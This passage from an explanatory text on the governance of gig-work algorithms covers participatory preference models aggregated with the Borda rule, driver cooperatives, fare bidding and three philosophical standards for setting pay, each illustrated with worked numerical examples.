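1. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance, local poverty and the time since their last donation, and chose who should get the food.
2. Software fitted a model to those choices, giving each feature a weight. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and they checked whether the result represented their views.
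3. When a donation arrived, every participant's model ranked all the eligible organizations.
4. The system combined the rankings with the Borda rule, a voting method that gives the last of n candidates 0 points, the next 1, and so on up to n − 1 for the first.
5. Staff saw the organizations with the most points and made the final choice.

When applied to past donations, the algorithm directed more food to poorer areas with less access to groceries than the staff had, without making volunteers drive much farther. Participants considered the process fairer, and building the models exposed inconsistencies in how staff had made decisions. The comparison used old records and a small group of volunteers, so it can't show how well the system would work once recipients learned to influence it.

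The method is easy to apply to dispatch. Of the three free drivers in the first example, Ana was closest to the customer, Ben would accept the lowest pay and Carla had waited longest. Suppose a separate model represents each interest.

| Model | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Ana | Ben | Carla |
| Platform | Ben | Carla | Ana |
| Drivers | Carla | Ben | Ana |

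Ben wins with 4 points, ahead of Carla with 3 and Ana with 2. If the drivers' model counts twice as much as each of the others, Ben and Carla tie at 5, so Carla gets the job only if it counts for more than that. The result depends on the weights, and someone still has to choose them.

Giving each person one vote wouldn't solve the problem, because customers far outnumber drivers. When Lee and colleagues asked participants to divide voting power among the groups, participants gave the most to the nonprofit's staff, who saw the whole operation. Drivers might not give that much power to a company that profits from paying them less. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) addresses a related problem by proposing a ranking rule for making a long series of decisions proportional, so that a minority isn't outvoted every time. With such a rule, customers' preferences could decide most individual matches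 while drivers still got their proportional share of influence over a month.

A vote on dispatch has other weaknesses that did not show up with food donations. Drivers would gain from training their models to favor drivers like themselves, whereas nobody at 412 Food Rescue stood to earn more by misreporting their preferences. Whoever runs the system also decides which drivers are candidates and which features the models can consider. If a platform let drivers vote but hid what customers pay, for example, no model could vote on the take rate. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests the Borda rule for AI systems assembled from many people's contributions, but acknowledges that its own systems were built and run centrally and did not amount to collective governance.

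Workers have also redesigned parts of these systems more directly. *Power to the People?* (2022), a paper on participation in AI, mentions algorithmic tools that workers help design to improve their well-being. It also cites Turkopticon, which lets people who do small online tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk evaluate those who hire them. Like the Shipt workers' text-message bot, Turkopticon didn't need the platform's agreement. That made it possible to build, but it also let the platform leave its own rules unchanged.

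### Workers as owners

If workers owned the platform, they could choose its objective without having to persuade anyone. The Drivers Cooperative launched a ride-hailing app in New York City in 2021 and set its commission at 15 percent. On a $20 fare, that leaves the driver $17, compared with $14 in the first example.

A cooperative has difficulty finding enough customers. Pickup distance falls with the square root of the number of free drivers, so a cooperative with one twenty-fifth as many free drivers as Uber would have pickups five times as long. A customer who waits 4 minutes for Uber would wait 20 for the cooperative, and few people will wait that long to support it. Waiting matters less for trips booked in advance, and the cooperative has relied heavily on these, including rides to medical appointments. Having few customers can also lower drivers' hourly earnings even if each trip pays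 more, since a driver who finds one $17 trip an hour earns less than one who finds two $14 trips.

Ownership doesn't settle conflicts among workers either. Members who wanted the highest hourly income would have a reason to vote against admitting new drivers, since each one lengthens everyone else's wait for work. A cooperative could keep admitting drivers, but its members would earn less per hour, and customers would still have no say unless the cooperative gave them one.

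### Workers who name their own price

Drivers could also set pay themselves, trip by trip. On inDrive, an app that operates in dozens of countries, the customer proposes a fare. Drivers can accept it, ignore it or ask for more, and the customer chooses among those who respond. The platform charges a commission, but its algorithm doesn't set the fare.

In the earlier example, Ana, Ben and Carla have reservation pay of $13, $10 and $12. If the customer always picks the lowest bid, the drivers undercut one another until Carla drops out at $12, and Ben gets the job for about $12, ignoring the commission. A platform that knew everyone's reservation pay would have charged the customer $20, paid Ben $10 and kept the rest. Compared with that, bidding leaves Ben $2 better off and saves the customer $8.

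Ben's gain depends on Carla, not on his right to name a price. If another available driver would do the trip for $10.50, Ben has to match that. When many drivers are idle, bidding can push pay close to the least any driver in the area would accept. Chinese truckers complained of this on Yunmanman. A minimum bid would prevent that, but someone other than the individual driver would have to set it.

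### Three standards for one pay decision

Who chooses the objective is a separate question from what they should choose, since a union could demand an unfair rule and a platform could adopt a fair one. Philosophers have proposed several standards for judging the chosen objective, and these standards lead to different conclusions even in a very simple case.

In the earlier example, Dana will do a job for £6, Eli will do one for £10, and each of the two jobs is worth £13 to the platform. Each worker's gain is their pay minus the least they would accept.

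| Pay | Dana's gain | Eli's gain | Platform's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £6 each (Eli declines) | £0 | £0 | £7 | £7 |
| £6 for Dana, £10 for Eli | £0 | £0 | £10 | £10 |
| £10 each | £4 | £0 | £6 | £10 |
| £12 each | £6 | £2 | £2 | £10 |
| £13 each | £7 | £3 | £0 | £10 |

Someone who wants to maximize total benefit gives every party a weight of 1. This rules out paying £6 each, because a worthwhile job goes undone. The other four rows tie, including the one in which the platform uses Dana's history to pay her as little as possible, because moving £4 from Dana to the platform leaves the total unchanged. A utilitarian, who cares about well-being rather than money itself, could reply that £4 does more for Dana than for a shareholder, but then the weights are no longer equal.

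Giving priority to the worst off means deliberately weighting people's gains unequally. If Dana is the poorest of those affected and her gains count double, the five rows score £7, £10, £14, £16 and £17, so the best pay is £13. Any extra weight on Dana has the same result, because each additional pound of pay costs the platform £2 and gives the workers £2, and Dana's share of that now counts for more. Anyone applying this standard also needs to know that Dana is poor, which her willingness to accept £6 doesn't prove.

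The third standard is that each party could accept the terms. Taken literally, this rules out very little, since Dana does accept £6. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's stricter version is that no one could reasonably reject the rule. Dana could reject personalized pay, because it lets the platform profit from her need when other rules would leave everyone with something. The platform could reject £13, which leaves it nothing. One way to set pay by this standard is to make the smallest gain as large as possible, which gives £12. At £12, the calculation in effect gives Eli twice the platform's weight, and gives Dana none because she already gains more than either.

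All three answers change if the platform has other costs. Suppose it needs £3 from the two jobs to pay for insurance. Giving Dana priority then supports paying £11.50, the third standard supports £11, and maximizing the total allows any uniform pay from £10 to £11.50. A platform that wanted to pay less could claim that it needs £6, which would lower the upper limit on pay to £10. Dana, her union or the people voting in a voting system would have to see the platform's accounts to check this.
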